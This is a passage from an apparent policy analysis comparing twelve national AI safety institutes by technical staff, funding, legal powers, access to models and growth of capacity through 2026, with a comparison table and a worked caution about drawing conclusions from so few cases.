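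Low pay has a similar effect, because even committed evaluators may leave after a few years for a company that pays far more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn the government not to overstretch them. The government has been giving them more work. In October 2026 Narayan gave the institute a significant role in shaping international technical standards. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents that involve AI agents. The extra £120 million will help only if the institute can hire enough people for the new work. Otherwise its experts will have less time for tests.

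An institute can lose access to models much faster than it loses skill. The British institute lost early access to new American models for at least 17 days without losing any evaluators. The Cabinet Office announced that tests of the latest models were under way "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The institute therefore seems to need the goodwill of both, and either could withdraw it again. The memorandums between Australia's AI Safety Institute and developers are probably no more secure, at least until parliament passes the new law.

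Britain is building a similar dependence into its new AI Biosecurity Lab, because OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The credits can support much useful work, but a government that may one day have to criticise the donors should have another way to pay for its computing.

### How much a dozen cases can show

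The table compares the twelve bodies. "Shock" refers to the events of 2026, and a dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Body | Technical staff | Network member | Effect of a shock | Money | Law | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Many from the start | Yes | Possibly £120 million | Large | No duty | Grew from a strong start |
| United States | Some from the start | Yes | Possibly more agreements | Small | No duty | Gained, then lost freedom to publish |
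| South Korea | A few on loan at first | Yes | — | Rising, amount unknown | In force since January 2026 | Gained |
| EU | Some | Yes | — | From existing budgets at first | Strong powers | Can run shared tests |
| Singapore | Before it became an institute | Yes | — | Research grant from 2022 | — | Unchanged |
| Canada | Mostly outside the institute | Yes | — | Moderate, much of it for outside research | — | Unchanged |
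| Japan | Few | Yes | New plan, no staffing target | Large since December 2025 | Businesses must cooperate | No tests of its own yet |
| India | In outside projects | No | — | Very small | — | No sign of its own tests |
| Kenya | A small team | Yes | — | — | Planned | No sign that it runs models |
| France | In its member bodies | Yes | — | — | — | Too early to tell |
| Australia | Recruited in 2026 | Yes | More work, no known money | Small | Planned | Too early to tell |
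| Germany | Borrowed | No | — | — | — | Too early to tell |

Having technical staff best matches which bodies gained capacity. All four at the top of the table had people who could run tests, while most of those below had few such people or relied on outsiders. Singapore is the main exception because it started with real expertise but shows no clear growth.

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes. Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and twelve bodies can cover at most twelve of them. Three of the bodies are too new to judge, which leaves nine.

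With so few cases, a good match can easily be luck. Suppose that four of the nine institutes gained capacity, and that all four had some feature shared by five of the nine. There are 126 ways to choose four institutes out of nine, and in five of them all four have the feature, so the chance of such a match would be

5 ÷ 126 ≈ 4%

if the feature had no effect at all. That sounds low. But anyone who checks five unrelated features of this kind has about an 18% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The real odds are probably worse, because it is tempting to describe an institute's early staff as capable once its later tests are known.

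The institutes also influence one another. Britain supplied software and advice, Japan copied Britain's target, and an American decision interrupted British tests. The twelve cases therefore provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would. Most of the evidence on responses to the shocks comes from Britain, Japan and Australia, and a single budget document from Seoul or Singapore could change the comparison.
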